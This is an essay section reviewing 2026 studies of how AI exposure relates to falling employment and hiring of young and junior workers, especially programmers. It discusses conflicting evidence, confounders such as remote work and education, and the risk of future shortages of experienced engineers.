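In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked beyond programmers and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could help with. They used payroll records up to June 2026 from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month.

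From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

As in Raymond and Dillon's study, the difference came from hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations were no more likely than others to leave their jobs. However, one study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite found signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs in California, so the pattern may differ between places and groups.

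It is unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, then lost ground before ChatGPT appeared. By late 2022 they were back to about their pre-pandemic position, but they kept declining for more than three years after that, which a simple return to normal can't explain.

Education is harder to account for. The gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI is about 18 percentage points, but adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation reduces it to 9. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the smaller figure is the better estimate. But if AI is especially good at what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

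Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large national Census Bureau survey, too little to distinguish from zero. The difference between the sources matters less for programmers, because the two nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in one and 21 in the other. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the researchers' findings, says they don't consider any single study definitive.

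### Conflicting studies

Some other studies also find that employers want fewer beginners. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, researchers in the US and the UK have found less hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI since 2022. In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) analysed nearly all US online job advertisements. They counted a software developer vacancy as junior if it asked for three years' experience or less. In the year after ChatGPT's release, junior vacancies fell by about 15% relative to senior ones. The fall was smaller in related technical occupations, and there was none in mechanical engineering.

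Part of that fall comes from employers asking for more experience under the same job title. If a firm changes its requirement from three years to four, the vacancy moves from the junior group to the senior one, even if the work is the same. That still shuts out beginners, but it doesn't mean the job has gone. The shift began almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have reorganised their work around it. Employers may have been reacting to what they expected from AI, or taking advantage of a weak job market to be more selective.

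However, Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues at LinkedIn and GitHub found in *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* (2026) that firms that adopted Copilot were 3% to 5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, mainly because they hired more beginners. The new hires also had about 5% more skills outside programming.

The two studies may disagree because firms chose whether to adopt Copilot. Raymond and Dillon found that the adopters had been hiring more before it went on sale, so their hiring could look strong afterwards even if Copilot reduced it. The studies also measure different things. A firm that hires four engineers a month instead of six has cut its hiring by a third, but it is just as likely as before to hire at least one. The results could also both be right, because the LinkedIn and GitHub researchers followed many more firms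 (tens of thousands, according to Probabl's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*), and smaller firms may have responded to Copilot by expanding.

Remote work is another possible cause of the decline in junior hiring. Beginners are harder to train when their colleagues work from home, and programming is easy to do remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss a study by Lambert and Schindler that found much of the apparent link between AI and weak junior hiring disappeared after accounting for remote work. When Brynjolfsson's team followed its method as closely as they could with the ADP data, the link remained. The two teams used different data and defined "junior" differently, so the question is still open.

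Most of these results suggest that firms have become less willing to hire junior programmers since 2022. Raymond and Dillon provide the best evidence that AI is one of the causes, because their comparison doesn't depend on which firms chose to adopt it. But their estimate is too imprecise to show whether the effect is small or very large.

### Is it because juniors don't talk to users?

The argument that programmers are safe predicts this pattern, because a junior programmer usually gets a task that somebody else has already specified.

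Raymond and Dillon's explanation is similar but broader. They suggest that junior jobs with a lot of coding consist mainly of separate tasks, which a firm can specify, delegate and check fairly cheaply. Experienced engineers also write code, but they combine it with designing systems, making judgements that need domain knowledge, and taking responsibility for work across several teams. Talking to users is at most one part of what they do besides coding.

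Other advantages could protect experienced programmers who never meet a user. They are better at noticing when code is wrong, employers trust them with responsibility for a payment system, and they may know why an odd-looking line of code has to stay. Any of these could explain why firms hire fewer juniors, even though novices gained the most from AI in the autocomplete experiments.

Suppose a bank employs two engineers with ten years' experience each. One interviews loan officers about the software they need, and the other keeps the database running. If finding out what users want protects programmers, the bank should keep hiring people like the first but hire fewer like the second. If experience protects them instead, both should be equally safe. Neither Raymond and Dillon nor Brynjolfsson and colleagues can test this, because their records show a person's occupation and age or seniority,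 but not how much time they spend with users.

Two of the findings suggest that contact with users doesn't explain which junior roles firms kept hiring for. The first is that junior hiring held up in infrastructure, cybersecurity, systems and design engineering (mostly the design of hardware and physical products). People in these roles run networks, defend them against attack or design equipment. They do less coding, but most of them probably spend little time asking users what software should do.

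The second is that young workers have also lost ground in customer support, where much of the job is finding out what people want. The questions are usually more routine than those a clinic would have to answer about its cancellation policy, so they may be easier for AI to handle. Still, asking people what they need doesn't by itself make a job safe for beginners. The wider pattern also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, so an explanation that applies only to software can't account for it.

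Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge. They use the term for what workers learn through practice, and they measure it partly by how much experience and on-the-job training an occupation requires. Requirements engineers use it for what users leave unsaid. A skilled mechanic has plenty of the first kind without having to draw anything out of a customer, so the finding doesn't directly support the argument.

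The job advertisements provide the best support for the argument. Westby and colleagues found that the remaining junior vacancies put more emphasis on communication, problem solving and attention to detail, but not on technical AI skills. Communication could include interviewing users, but it could also mean working well with other programmers. To find out which, someone would have to check what the people hired into these jobs do.

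### Who will become the next experts?

Westby and colleagues warn that firms that stop hiring junior programmers may run short of senior ones later. Raymond and Dillon suggest that such a shortage might eventually lead firms to hire more juniors again.

A shortage of experienced programmers could take years to appear. Suppose a company has 100 of them, and 8% leave each year. It hires 16 juniors a year, and half stay the five years it takes to become experienced, so eight newly experienced programmers replace those who leave. The company then cuts junior hiring by 40%. For the first five years, it still has 100 experienced programmers, because juniors hired before the cut are still becoming experienced. After that, fewer than five a year do. Fifteen years after the cut, the company has about 77 experienced programmers, and the number is still falling towards 60.

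That might not be a problem. If AI makes each experienced programmer 30% more productive over those fifteen years, 77 can do the work of 100. Given how quickly agents have been improving, a company could reasonably bet on this. But it would have to bet long before knowing the result, and if it was wrong, it couldn't quickly produce people with ten years' experience.

The company could also hire experienced people from its competitors, but that doesn't work if every company has cut back on training. Each has a reason to leave training to the others, because a junior it spent years teaching can take a job elsewhere. AI makes this worse because juniors used to offset part of the cost of their training by doing simple but useful work, and an agent can now do much of that work for less. Higher pay for experienced programmers would encourage more people to train, but they would still need an employer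 to give them a first job.

The argument that programmers are safe depends on people still having a way to get domain knowledge. Programmers often pick it up while coding. Someone who spends two years fixing faults in payroll software learns a lot about overtime rules, sick pay and what payroll staff complain about. If an agent fixes the faults, the programmer may never learn these things, and so may never become good at asking payroll staff what they need. A firm could instead have beginners work alongside the staff while agents write the code. That might teach them about the field faster than fixing faults would, but the firm would be paying them while getting little useful code from them.

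A shortage of programmers who know payroll would matter less if payroll staff directed the agents themselves. But the firm would still need engineers to check and repair the agents' work, and those engineers also need entry-level jobs where they can learn to do it.

The users' own knowledge may also become scarcer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list bookkeeping clerks and receptionists among the workers relatively exposed to AI. If a clinic lets AI answer the phones and stops hiring receptionists, in a few years nobody there may know which appointments need an interpreter or why the nurses want to speak to certain patients before they cancel. AI could find some of this in the clinic's records, but the rest would be lost when the last receptionist left.
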